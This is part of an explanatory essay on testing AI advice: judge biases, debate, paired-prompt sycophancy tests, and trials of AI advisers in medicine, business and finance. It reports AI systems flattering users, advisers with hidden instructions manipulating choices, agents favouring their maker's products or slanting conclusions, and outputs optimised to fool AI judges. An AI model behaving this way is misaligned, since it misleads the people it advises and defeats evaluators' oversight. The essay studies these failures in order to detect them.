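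*Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) found a similar effect when one of two competing answers used more assertive language. This typically shifted the probabilities of the judges' verdicts by 4 to 11 percentage points, although one grading method kept the shift to 2 points or less. Such a bias would penalise an adviser who is honest about uncertainty. If one adviser tells the owner of the lighting firm that the radar light has a 70% chance of success and another says it will succeed, the judge may favour the second answer because it is more assertive, even though its overconfidence makes it worse advice.

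### Judges that favour their own family

A model that gives its own answers high marks may be biased, or its answers may be better. In the study by Ansari and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of competing answers, but the other judges also tended to put Opus first. The researchers therefore compared the rank each judge gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven judges gave that answer. If a model puts its answer second and the others put it fourth on average, its self-preference is two places.

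All eight judges favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest bias, at 2.94 places. Even Qwen 3.8 27B, whose answers usually came near the bottom, ranked them 0.32 places higher than the other judges did. The judges showed this bias without seeing the models' names, and revealing the names reduced it slightly, so hiding them is not much of a safeguard.

These figures don't show that the other judges were right. A model that rates a certain treatment as best may both recommend it and give high marks to answers that recommend it, and the physicians hadn't finished checking the answers. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) proposes a stricter test for questions with known answers. It compares how often a judge votes for its own wrong answers with how often it votes for another model's wrong answers. A judge that can't solve the problem may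 approve both equally often, which would indicate incompetence rather than self-preference.

Judges also favour answers from related models. Awuni and colleagues found that judges gave answers from their own family 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support than other judges gave the same answers. Text from a judge's own family was also more predictable to that judge, and adjusting for this reduced the estimated effect by 61%. Familiarity may therefore explain much of the bias, though the study did not test whether it causes the bias. A company that uses one model to choose among several advisers could pick the adviser that writes most like the judge.

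### Training a judge on experts' ratings

Researchers can improve a judge with better prompts or further training. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* used the expert ratings in the LMCA dataset to train Qwen 3.6-27B, a fairly small open model. The model read a critique and rated it with a single digit from 0 to 9. The researchers took the average of all ten possible digits, weighted by the probability the model gave each one. Training moved those probabilities towards the expert's rating, so the model could learn without a written explanation of each rating.

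With training, the share of worthless model-written critiques that scored 0.9 or more out of 1 fell from 29% to 0%. Training also closed about half the gap in ranking error between this model and the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8.

The improvement held when the researchers reworded the critiques, but was less clear with Mandarin translations. On the translations, the trained model did worse than the untrained one in two of five tests, each using a different split of the data. Longer training seemed to help. In a follow-up on one split, it cut the ranking error from 0.111 to 0.053 in English and from 0.098 to 0.055 in Mandarin.

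Neither check rules out that the ratings depend on superficial features that survive rewording and translation, such as the type of objection or the amount of detail. The critique about Aunt Dahlia's beliefs, which Claude Opus 4 overrated, would resemble a familiar objection in any language. Rewording also made little difference to the ratings before training, when the model still gave high scores to worthless critiques. Stable ratings are therefore weak evidence of good judgement. Since one person provided most of the dataset's ratings, the model may also have learned her particular standards.

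The 0% result also warrants some caution because it comes from a single test with only 58 worthless critiques written by models. A judge that overrated 2% of such critiques would still have a 31% chance of overrating none of the 58.

Even a judge's rare errors matter when another system is selected or trained for high scores from that judge. Suppose a system writes 100 worthless critiques and submits the one that the judge rates highest. If each has an independent 2% chance of fooling the judge, there is an 87% chance that at least one will. Training the system on the judge's scores would make critiques that fool the judge more common. The researchers hope to use such judges for training and expect this to be a major problem, but they have not yet tested it. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, training for people's approval similarly made wrong answers more convincing.

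### Harder tasks without an answer key

The owner's question has no answer key, so a judge would have to work out what good advice would be. *AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, August 2026) measured how AI judges perform in a similar position, but on tool use rather than advice. In tool use, a model receives a request and chooses which software tools to call, with what inputs and in what order.

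Six AI judges marked these plans, both with and without a correct solution for reference. The researchers compared the judges' marks with those of a program that applied fixed rules. They made requests harder by making them more ambiguous without changing the correct solution.

Agreement with the program fell as requests became harder, and it fell about 1.5 times as fast when the judges had no reference solution. For example, when the judge QwQ-32B marked plans by Llama 3.1 8B, its agreement fell from 94.2% on easy requests to 84.1% on hard ones with a reference, and from 91.2% to 76.6% without one.

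Verma and colleagues report that, on hard requests without a reference, all six judges agreed with the program 77% to 82% of the time for four of the five models that wrote the plans. Their detailed results fit that range only loosely, but the six judges were within about 4 points of each other for any one of those models, so using a larger judge made little difference. Combining all six did not beat the best single judge, which suggests they made many of the same mistakes. Letting QwQ-32B reason at length changed its agreement by at most 0.3 points.

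A reference answer can also mislead a judge. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the program less often when they had one, because they penalised plans that reached the same result in a different order. On medium and hard requests, Gemini did equally well with the right reference and with one from an unrelated task. Advice usually allows more than one good answer, so a judge given one expert's recommendation might mark down a different but equally sound one.

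A person who checked 120 of the hard cases agreed with the program's marks on 92.7% of them, so the marks are not perfect either. No comparable program exists for advice, so we can't tell from these percentages how accurately a judge would mark the reply about the radar light. But they suggest that a judge checked only on easy questions with known answers will seem more reliable than it is on difficult ones.

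### Grading a system that knows more than its graders

An AI system may eventually give advice that neither experts nor other models can fully assess. One proposal for assessing such advice, made in 2018, is debate, in which two models argue for opposing answers and a person decides which model has won. The hope is that a false claim is easier to expose than to defend, so a judge who could not find the mistake alone will recognise it once the other model points it out.

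Assisted critique is easier to judge, because the judge only has to decide whether a particular objection is correct. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Human Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested a method that combines critique with debate in mathematics. One model writes a question and its own answer, and a second model may challenge either. If both survive, the second model gives its own answer, and the first must accept it or point to a specific error, such as a step that doesn't follow. The two then debate the alleged error for up to five turns each. A panel of other models votes on it, and if the vote isn't unanimous, people with degrees in mathematics or computer science decide.

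In each of 44 areas of mathematics, eight models wrote a question each and attempted the others' questions. The resulting ranking had correlations of 0.82 to 0.85 with results from three established mathematics contests. People judged the disputed errors, and when each model judged them instead, its decisions matched the people's 87% to 93% of the time. GPT-3.5 was by far the weakest at answering the questions but was among the models that matched most often, so deciding whether someone has found an error seems much easier than solving the problem. These are raw percentages, so some of the agreement may be due to chance, and the main results don't show how much the debate itself helped.

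With this method, a confirmed error shows that an answer is wrong, but the lack of one doesn't show that the answer is right, because the critics who examined it may have missed something. If all the models share a blind spot, no critic will raise the resulting error, or the panel may unanimously reject a correct objection before any person sees it.

Marro and colleagues also warn against extending the method to ethics or policy analysis, where mistakes may be harder to check. This is partly true of business advice too. The owner can confirm in a minute a critic's claim that a plan for the radar light counts the same $20,000 twice, but she can't confirm a claim that a large rival will copy the light, so she may side with whichever model argues better. The persuasion experiments give reason to worry about this, although the persuaders had no opponent to challenge their false claims. Training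 models to win debates would also reward arguments that persuade judges for the wrong reasons.

### Leaving the verdict to a later evaluator

Another option is to wait for a better grader. Ozzie Gooen, who develops software for forecasting and decision analysis, has proposed that an AI system recommend a strategy today and that the AI evaluator most trusted in ten years' time score it. Until then, people could use forecasters' predictions of that score, and the later evaluation would show which forecasters were right. Instead of fixing a date, people could wait until some system met an agreed standard.

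This would turn a question with no checkable answer into a forecast that someone can eventually score. It could apply even to whether the owner should accept the lower offer to protect her staff, which sales figures won't settle. Forecasters would also have a reason to look past a reply's style if they expected the later evaluator to look past it.

But they would be predicting the evaluator's verdict, which may be wrong. If the evaluator favoured confident answers or answers from its own model family, the most accurate forecast would include that bias. Ten years is also a long time to wait for feedback, and by then the evaluator would probably know what had happened to the firm. It would have to judge the advice by what the adviser could have known at the time, or it might repeat the outcome bias that Baron and Hershey found in people.

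A shorter trial could test part of the idea. Forecasters could predict how next year's best model will rate a set of today's recommendations, and experts could check a sample of that model's ratings. Even if the forecasts were accurate, training an adviser to raise its predicted score would reward any reply that the forecasters overrated, and the error would be corrected only when the later evaluator rated the reply.

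## Does the advice change with who asks or what the adviser prefers?

Testers can already detect some faults in advice without an answer key or a better evaluator. They change a detail that should make no difference, such as which side of a dispute the user is on, and check whether the answer changes too. If it does, at least one of the two answers is wrong, even if nobody knows which.

### One dispute, two clients

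Suppose the owner of the lighting firm sues her radar chip supplier for $40,000 because the chips arrived too late for the spring season. She describes the case to an AI system, which estimates her chance of winning at 65%. The supplier gives it the same facts, and it estimates his chance at 70%. Only one of them can win, so the two estimates should add up to no more than 100%, but they add up to 135%.

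The tester can measure the bias without knowing the owner's real chance, because the system's two overstatements add up to 35 percentage points whatever that chance is. If her real chance is 50%, the system overstated it by 15 points and the supplier's by 20. If her real chance is 35%, the system overstated it by 30 points and the supplier's by 5.

Such flattery can cost both sides money. Suppose a trial would cost each side $5,000. The owner expects to win $26,000 on average (65% of $40,000), or $21,000 after costs, so she will refuse any smaller settlement. The supplier expects to pay $12,000 plus his costs, so he won't offer more than $17,000, and they go to court. If both had believed the owner's chance was 50%, both would have accepted any settlement between $15,000 and $25,000.

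This paired-prompt test works like the tests of whether a model's probabilities are consistent with each other, except that the tester changes the user instead of the question. As in those tests, consistent answers can still be wrong.

Both prompts must contain the same facts. If each party wrote their own account, the owner might leave out an email in which she agreed to a later delivery date, and the system could reasonably give conflicting answers. The tester should also repeat each prompt, because a model's answers vary by chance. If a system recommends suing in 30 of 40 replies to one wording and 20 of 40 replies to the other, the gap of 25 percentage points is about 2.4 times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. With ten replies to each wording, the same percentage gap would be 1.2 times its standard error.

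### Siding with the user

In *ELEPHANT* (2025), Cheng, Yu and colleagues tested for this kind of sycophancy by giving models both sides of moral conflicts, written as if each party were asking for advice. In 48% of cases, the models told both parties that they were not in the wrong. This is weaker evidence of sycophancy than two incompatible probabilities, because both people in a quarrel can have behaved reasonably. But a model that backs whoever is asking gives neither person any information about who was at fault.

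Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than human respondents did, even when users described deceiving someone or breaking the law. (If people endorsed 40 actions out of 100, the models would endorse about 60.) Some of the cases came from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were to blame. When the forum's readers had agreed that the writer was in the wrong, the models still sided with the writer 51% of the time.

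The same study included three experiments with 2,405 participants in total, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model. After a single sycophantic conversation, people were more convinced that they had been right and less willing to take responsibility or repair the relationship. They also rated the sycophantic replies as better and were more willing to use that model again, so a developer who trained a model on users' ratings could make the problem worse. The experiments mainly measured people's intentions soon afterwards, not how their relationships turned out. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the gap between current models and people may be larger or smaller.

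A system can slant its wording to please the user even when its calculations stay the same. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026), researchers told Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to select findings that supported a hypothesis. The agent's statistical estimates hardly changed, but its written conclusions almost always presented the evidence as supportive. A tester would have needed to check both the estimates and the conclusions to detect the bias and see that it was mainly in the wording, not the analysis.

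### Advisers with aims of their own

Advice can also depend on what the adviser favours. *The Quiet Bundling* describes experiments on whether popular coding agents prefer their own company's AI models when they build software for a user. The paper presents such a preference as natural, but raises a concern about who would have the final say if people relied on these agents to act for them. A simple paired test is to give agents from two companies the same job and check whether each recommends its own maker's product.

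An adviser's prior beliefs can have a similar effect. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) measured agents' beliefs by asking them to choose between pairs of claims about elections, geopolitics and medicine. It then compared how the agents analysed the same numerical evidence when the question was framed to suit their beliefs and when it was framed to oppose them. The agents tended to reach a more affirmative conclusion, or a larger estimate, when the framing suited their beliefs, although one agent's yes-or-no conclusions stayed largely the same in two of the three subjects.

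Prior beliefs have a proper role. A doctor who reads one small trial of an implausible treatment should remain sceptical, but that scepticism should affect how far they trust the result, not the size of the difference they calculate from the trial's data.

Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment in which Sabour, Liu and colleagues gave some AI advisers a harmful aim. The 233 participants faced decisions such as choosing a fitness tracker or dealing with a fight with a close friend, and rated four options before and after consulting an adviser. The researchers designed one option to be the best. One adviser was neutral, one had a hidden instruction to promote a worse option, and one had the same instruction along with established techniques of influence.

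The two advisers with hidden aims multiplied the odds that people would prefer a worse option by about five to eight. A fivefold increase in the odds would, for example, raise the share of people preferring that option from 20% to about 56%. In the financial scenarios, 86.8% and 78.9% of participants still called these two advisers helpful, compared with 97.5% for the neutral one, a drop too small to alert anyone to the problem.

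### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

In that experiment, a grader who knew the best option could have caught the bad advice. Judging advice is harder when every option is reasonable. *Who’s Aligned to Whom* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, Anthropic, October 2026) studied 50 specialists in causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what causes what. Each used Claude Code to analyse data from a fictional farming cooperative and recommend whether to extend an advisory programme to all its farms or end it.

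The analysts had four analytical choices to make, which Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, sets out:

- whether to measure yield per hectare or per dollar of operating cost
- whether to compare farms' productivity directly, after adjusting for other differences, or compare how it changed over time
- whether to assess all the cooperative's farms or only those enrolled in the programme
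- whether to weight farms by how much they produced or count them equally.

A coin flip decided which of two defensible options the agent would favour for each choice and for the final recommendation. The analysts didn't know this. The agent made the best honest case for its option, and the researchers told it not to distort the data and to back down if the evidence went against it.

On the four analytical choices, the analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the agent had no influence. The agent's support made an analyst 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option. OBOZ.UA's *ШІ непомітно маніпулює нашими рішеннями*, a Ukrainian news report on the study, gives figures for each choice, from 81% for which farms to include to 92% for how to measure productivity.

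Many analysts may have had no firm view, but the agent also influenced those who did. *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, from the Romanian agency Mediafax, reports that analysts who had already stated a preference changed it 60% of the time when the agent argued for the other option and 6% of the time when it agreed with them.

The agent's direct influence on the final recommendation was smaller and less certain, at 17 percentage points (p = 0.069). By then, the analysts had their own estimate of the programme's effect and the cooperative board's threshold, a productivity gain of about 3% to 4%. But the agent had already helped to shape that estimate. In an analysis that Herdagdelen and colleagues had not planned in advance, the coin flips for the four analytical choices correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to extend or end the programme, compared with 61% for always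 guessing the more common recommendation.

When the analysts explained their choices afterwards, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Of the analysts, 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's, but the agent had influenced them about as much as it had influenced the others. Asking people how much they relied on an AI system is therefore a poor way to measure its influence.

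### Why grading each choice would find nothing wrong

A grader with a rubric would have given full marks for either option in every choice, because both were defensible. Checking for errors would even have made the agent look good. Serious methodological errors appeared in the work of three of the 50 analysts who used the agent and six of another 11 who chose to work without one. (Those 11 had less experience on average, so this comparison doesn't show that the agent prevented errors.)

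The bias appears only when someone compares analysts whose agents favoured different options. Suppose the programme's estimated effect averages 3.5% across all the defensible analyses, and each of the four choices raises or lowers it by half a percentage point. The estimate could then range from 1.5%, well below the board's threshold, to 5.5%, well above it. If analysts made each choice at random, only one in 16 would choose the higher option all four times. If the agent favoured the higher option every time and analysts followed it 86% of the time, about 55% of them would. Each report would look sound, but together the reports would overstate the programme's effect.

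A coin flip chose which argument each analyst heard, so the agent's preference was no evidence that its option was better. The Italian site TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* points out that following a convincing and methodologically sound argument doesn't mean giving up one's own judgement, which is a fair objection to calling the analysts gullible. But an analyst who had also heard an equally good case for the other option would have had less reason to follow either.

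The study used only 50 analysts and one task, and the researchers deliberately gave the agent strong preferences. An ordinary agent might have weaker preferences or none. The main worry is that many teams would use the same model and reach conclusions that look independent but aren't. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* offers some reassurance. In its experiments, which tested two agents, Codex used as wide a range of methods as teams of human analysts, and Claude Code used a much wider one. Both reached conclusions broadly similar to the human teams'. That result may not hold for other subjects, particularly ones on which the models have strong prior beliefs.

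*AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), on the Chinese site 凤凰网, reports that the researchers suggest two remedies. The agent could present the best case for both options, or it could ask for the user's view first. Asking first seems weaker on its own, given how many analysts abandoned a view they had already stated. Turner would have the agent point out each choice and explain why a competent analyst might choose differently, and would want to know how the conclusions change under the alternatives. The owner could ask for the same when an AI system estimates demand for her radar light.

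### How far should an adviser defer?

One possible solution is an adviser without preferences of its own. *Loyal Agents* (2026) includes instructions for something close to this. Under these instructions, the model should choose the option that best serves the user's stated goals, preferences and constraints, ignore the interests of anyone else who supplies information, and not accept a claim merely because it is confident or urgent. Such an adviser would be useful to an owner who gets some of their information from a chip supplier's sales brochure.

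But people's stated goals may be incomplete. Forethought, a research organisation, wants an adviser to do more than follow them when a decision is important. Its *AI for decision advice* compares replies from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in imagined future situations with the replies its author would want. The models often began a detailed analysis without enough context to be helpful. The author wanted them first to say how important the decision was and ask whether the person was approaching it in the right way, for instance whether to consult more people or consider more options.

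The author also wanted the adviser to raise ethical considerations the person might have missed, without applying pressure, and found that the models did this too rarely. The comparison relies on one person's view of a good reply, so it is better read as a proposal than a measurement of the models.

Under both approaches, an adviser shouldn't secretly serve someone else, but they differ over what counts as relevant. Suppose the owner asks which of the two offers for her firm will leave her with more money, and doesn't mention that the higher bidder would close the workshop. The loyal adviser is instructed not to cite irrelevant information, and the staff's jobs are irrelevant to the goal she stated. An adviser that followed Forethought's proposal would compare the money as she asked, mention the jobs once and leave the decision to her.

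One reason to defer to the owner is that she is entitled to set her own aims and may already have thought about her staff. Another is that if one company's model raised the same moral points with millions of people, that company's values could influence many decisions. Forethought accepts that an adviser could become annoying or push an agenda. The analysts' experience makes the risk of pushing an agenda more serious, since even an honest argument for one side can settle a choice. However, a brief mention would probably have less effect than the sustained case their agent made.

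But saying nothing can also influence the owner, because a reply that discusses only money makes money seem like the only thing at stake. A deeper objection to deference, from *Constructive Alignment* (2026), is that people partly form their preferences during the conversation. If an adviser has led the owner to care only about the price, satisfying that preference doesn't show that it respected her wishes. Michael Schrage, in work described by MIT IDE, similarly warns that an agent perfectly matched to what someone used to want can keep them from becoming the person they are choosing to be.

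Paired prompts can show whether an adviser raises ethical points evenly, though not how much it should defer. A tester could write one version in which the owner leans towards the higher offer and another in which she leans towards the lower one. An adviser that mentions the staff in the first should mention in the second that she would give up $100,000, which her family may need. If it questions her only when she leans towards the higher offer, it is promoting one answer. Its estimate of her tax bill should also be the same in both versions.

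### When the advice should change

Two people can properly receive different advice about the same product, because their goals, resources and ability to bear a loss may differ. A test that treated every difference as bias would reward an adviser for ignoring these factors. A tester can avoid this by scoring the estimate and the recommendation separately, and by including some changes that should matter and some that shouldn't. For the radar light, which has a 70% chance of success, the tester might expect the following.

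| Change in the owner's request | Estimated chance of success | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| She says a colleague proposed the light, not she | Same | Same |
| She says she is hoping for a yes | Same | Same, unless the choice is close |
| The firm has $110,000 in the bank, not $250,000 | Same | May change |
| She plans to sell the firm next year | Same | May change |
| A large rival has announced a cheaper radar light | Lower | May change |

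An adviser that always gave the same reply would do well on the first two rows and badly on the others. An adviser that raised its estimate to 85% because the owner sounded hopeful would fail the second row, even if its recommendation to launch was still correct.

Personal details are harder to classify because they can be clues to something relevant. Suppose an adviser recommends a riskier investment to a 30-year-old than to a 60-year-old. It may have assumed that the older person will need the money sooner. To find out, the tester can say in both prompts that the person won't need the money for 20 years, and give both people the same savings, income and willingness to accept losses. If the difference disappears, the adviser was guessing at missing facts and should have asked for them. If the difference remains, the adviser is responding to age itself or to something else that age suggests,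 such as health, which the tester can also specify before running the pair again. The same procedure works for a name, sex or nationality, and can show whether financial advice differs between groups for reasons unrelated to their finances.

Someone still has to decide which differences are legitimate, preferably before seeing any replies. Otherwise, testers' opinions of a model could determine whether they excuse a difference or call it bias. Experts may disagree about some details, such as whether an adviser should recommend less risk to someone who says she is anxious about money. Pairs that differ in such details can show how a model behaves, but they shouldn't count for or against it.

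## Do people who take AI advice decide better?

Most of the tests so far score what a model writes. But the owner of the lighting firm also has to describe her situation, understand the reply and decide what to do with it, and she can make mistakes at any of these steps. The most direct test is to give some people an AI adviser and others none, then compare how well the two groups decide.

Comparing owners who already use AI with owners who don't would be misleading. Suppose AI advice has no effect, and ambitious owners' profits grow by 10% a year while other owners' grow by 4%. If 80% of AI users are ambitious but only 30% of non-users are, users' profits will still grow by an average of 8.8% and non-users' by 5.8%. Assigning the AI adviser at random avoids this problem, because both groups will then contain about the same share of ambitious owners and will also tend to be alike in ways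 that nobody thought to measure. Any difference in results that is too large to be due to chance must then come from the adviser.

A model's score when tested alone may not predict how well people decide with its advice, because the tester gives the model the whole case and a user may not. Suppose a user mentions the crucial fact 70% of the time, the model then gives the right answer 95% of the time, and the user recognises and follows that answer 60% of the time. The user will act on the right advice about 40% of the time (0.70 × 0.95 × 0.60). A model that always gave the right answer when told that fact would raise this only to 42%.

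### Medical advice for the public

Bean, Payne and colleagues, in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, found a large gap of this kind. They gave each of 1,298 adults in the UK one or two of ten written cases, such as a student who suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each case, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

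The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to join a control group. People in the control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, and most searched the internet or relied on their own knowledge.

Given the full cases, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. Participants who used the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right course of action less than 44.2% of the time. The control group chose the right course of action about as often as the chatbot users, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. If a third of the chatbot users named a relevant condition, for example, those odds would mean that about 47% of the control group did.

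Much of the loss occurred before the models had mentioned the answer.

| Model named at least one relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| When given the full case | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| In conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |

Participants often left out details that the models needed. Of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, 16 began with only part of the necessary information. The participant mentioned more symptoms later in only 7 of those 16. A doctor would have asked about the missing symptoms, because patients often don't know which ones matter.

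Participants also had trouble choosing among the models' suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than picking from the suggestions at random. Some of the advice was inconsistent. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

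Two tests without human participants failed to predict these results. Models sometimes scored above 80% on multiple-choice questions about the same conditions when their users scored below 20% in the study. In the other test, language models played the patients. They named relevant conditions 60.7% of the time, but did well on different cases from real people. KlinikeBench and the consulting interviews in EnterpriseBench also use simulated people, so they may fail to predict results with real people too. The same is true of HealthBench, which grades replies without checking what a patient does next.

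Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and much stronger models had appeared by the time *Nature Medicine* published the study in 2026. The researchers expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks, but they don't know whether their users will do better too. A registered trial listed by Syfrah is close to a repeat of the study, randomly assigning members of the public to use either the Chinese model DeepSeek or a search engine to assess common illnesses.

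People with medical training may get more from a model. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 students diagnosed written cases. Those with a language model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. The students probably knew better than the public which symptoms to report and which suggestions to take seriously. But their task was also different, so we can't tell from the two trials how much of the benefit came from training.

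### A business adviser in Kenya

In a trial with real businesses, researchers can judge advice by its effect on revenue and profit, without needing experts to agree on the right answer. Otis, Clarke and colleagues ran a five-month trial with 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs, reported in *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*. Half, chosen at random, could ask GPT-4 for advice over WhatsApp, and the researchers had instructed it to act as a Kenyan business adviser. The other half received a standard business guide.

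The researchers could not detect an average effect on revenue or profit. But entrepreneurs whose businesses had been doing poorly before the trial did nearly 10% worse with the adviser, and those whose businesses had been doing well may have done over 15% better. Some weak businesses would have recovered with or without the adviser, so such recoveries can't explain the difference.

These opposite effects nearly cancel out. If half the businesses were weak and half strong, the average effect would be

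0.5 × (−10%) + 0.5 × 15% = 2.5%.

If 60% of the businesses were weak, the average effect would be zero. Even an average effect of 2.5% is very hard to detect, because profits vary so much between small businesses. If the standard deviation of profits were as large as the average profit, a trial with 320 businesses in each group would estimate the effect with a standard error of about 8 percentage points, more than three times the effect. Readers who saw only the average could therefore conclude that the adviser was harmless, even though it was costing the weaker businesses a tenth of their income.

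Both kinds of entrepreneur asked similar questions and received similar advice. Otis and colleagues therefore attribute the difference to which suggestions the entrepreneurs chose to carry out. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* also describes the entrepreneur's judgement as the key factor. Suppose an adviser tells the owner of the lighting firm that she could cut her prices, advertise more or drop her least profitable light. Each suggestion would help some firms and harm others, and a capable owner is more likely to know which one suits hers.

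The researchers did not randomly assign which suggestions people followed, so this explanation is less certain than the difference. If the explanation is right, a grader who read only the replies would have given the two groups' advice similar marks. In the Boston Consulting Group experiment, GPT-4 helped people with one task and hurt their performance on another, but in Kenya the same kind of help seems to have had opposite effects on people doing the same job.

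### A lifetime of financial advice

Five months is too short to judge advice about retirement, so *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) simulated what would happen if people followed a model's advice from the age of 22 until they died, at 90 at the latest. The researchers, from MIT and Stanford, first had 1,000 American adults describe their finances to an AI adviser and ask it how much to spend and how to invest. They kept the 952 responses that passed their checks.

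Each simulated person has a job, an income and savings. Every year, the program picks a request from a real respondent of similar age, income and employment status, and replaces the figures in it with the simulated person's own. GPT-5.2 gives advice, and a second model turns it into dollar amounts. The program then applies that year's investment returns and any change of job or income.

In one example, a 26-year-old takes home $62,223 a year and has $24,380 saved. GPT-5.2 advised keeping an emergency fund and investing perhaps 15% to 25% of gross pay. The second model turned this advice into spending $44,378, adding $5,400 to safe savings and putting $12,445 into a broad stock fund.

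Choukhmane and colleagues compared the results with life-cycle theory, the standard economic account of how people should save and spend over their lives. In the theory, a person tries to maximise the expected value of

u(c₀) + βu(c₁) + β²u(c₂) + …,

where c is spending in each year, u is the satisfaction it brings, and β (beta) is how much next year counts relative to this one. An extra dollar brings more satisfaction in a lean year than in a prosperous one, so people should save when their income is high and draw on those savings when it is low. They should also spread their risks, and usually hold less in stocks as they get older and have fewer years of wages ahead of them.

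By this standard, the broad advice was good. Nearly all the simulated people owned stocks, mostly through diversified funds, and reduced their holdings after about age 45. A third of the respondents owned no stocks. Almost all the simulated people had more than $10,000 in savings by age 30, whereas over 20% of respondents in every age group had less than that. Much of this improvement came from following the advice every year from the start of working life. When the researchers applied a single round of advice to the respondents' actual finances, it raised the share who owned stocks by only about 5 to 10 percentage points.

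The advice was worse when circumstances changed. Simulated people who lost their jobs lost about half their income, and the model's advice was to cut spending by a similar proportion, even when they had plenty of savings. Its recommended spending in retirement was also too low. Over 98% of the recommended withdrawals were at or below 4% of savings, a common rule of thumb that doesn't depend on a person's circumstances.

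The model's advice also rarely included rebalancing, which means restoring the intended mix of investments by selling some of whatever has risen. If someone has 60% of their money in stocks and stocks rise by 50% while everything else stays the same, stocks will make up 69% of the total. The advice usually covered only new savings, not existing investments.

Choukhmane and colleagues measured how cautious the advice was by calculating which value of β would best explain it. The result was 1.034, which means that spending at 62 would count about 3.8 times as much as spending at 22. People usually value the present at least as much as the future, so β should be 1 or less. They suggest that advising people to save too much might still make sense if most of them save less than they are told to. Whether the advice is good according to the theory therefore depends on how people respond to it, which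 the simulation doesn't test.

The researchers then gave GPT-5.2 a more detailed request that listed all the relevant figures and asked it to use life-cycle planning. This lowered β to 0.99 and made spending steadier after a job loss, but it didn't fix the lack of rebalancing. So some of the faults came partly from what ordinary people asked, and at least one came mainly from the model.

What people wrote in their requests also affected how much wealth the advice they received would have produced. The researchers repeated the simulation with requests from one group at a time, keeping incomes and investment returns the same.

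| Who wrote the requests | Wealth at 60, compared with the other group | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| People who got at least one of five financial literacy questions wrong | $46,000 (4.1%) lower | Less money in stocks |
| People who had not used AI for financial advice | $100,000 (5.7%) lower | Less saving |
| Women | $60,000 (4.1%) lower | Less money in stocks |

Less wealth doesn't necessarily mean worse advice, because holding fewer stocks also reduces risk, and some people may have said they wanted to be careful. To find out how much of the difference between men and women came from the model, Choukhmane and colleagues ran a paired test in which they randomly added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" to requests that didn't reveal the writer's sex.

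In a single year, the model recommended putting 1.50 percentage points less in diversified stock funds when a request was written by a woman and labelled female than when it was written by a man and labelled male. About two-thirds of the gap (0.96 points) came from what women wrote, and one-third (0.54 points) from the label alone. MIT Sloan (2026) notes that the gap may reflect a reasonable inference about women's circumstances or a bias from the training data. In either case, the model could ask the user instead. A single user would be unlikely to notice the gap, because the recommended percentage in stocks typically varied much more when the same question was asked five times (a standard deviation of 6.5 points).

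Choukhmane and colleagues stress that their results show the effect of following the advice, not of receiving it. The simulated people follow the advice exactly, whereas the Kenyan entrepreneurs chose which suggestions to follow, and some ended up worse off. The simulation also leaves out decisions about debt, housing and insurance.

### When the adviser is wrong

A person who asks for advice can also decide that they don't know enough to act yet. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested how access to AI affects this choice. In five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as a character's hairstyle in *The Grand Budapest Hotel*, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose questions that the AI system, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong.

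In one experiment, people without AI declined to answer 44% of the questions, compared with 3% for people who could consult it. Across the conditions in which mistakes carried no penalty, people without AI answered 27.5% of the questions correctly, and people with AI answered 9.2% correctly. So the people with AI must have abandoned some answers they would have got right on their own. In the experiment that also measured confidence, people with AI rated their confidence at 75.9 out of 100, compared with 29.6 for people without it.

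Paying for accuracy helped a little. In three of the experiments, some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining. In the first, payment raised the share of correct answers among people with AI from 10% to 17%, partly because they consulted it less often. But they still declined only 2% of the questions, so they got about 81% wrong and lost an average of 6.4 cents per question. People without AI got 33% right and declined 21%, for an average loss of 1.3 cents, so both groups would have done better by declining every question.

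In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically. Without payment, people who saw it declined 1% of the questions, while people who didn't see it declined 35%. The effect therefore does not depend on people choosing to ask for help.

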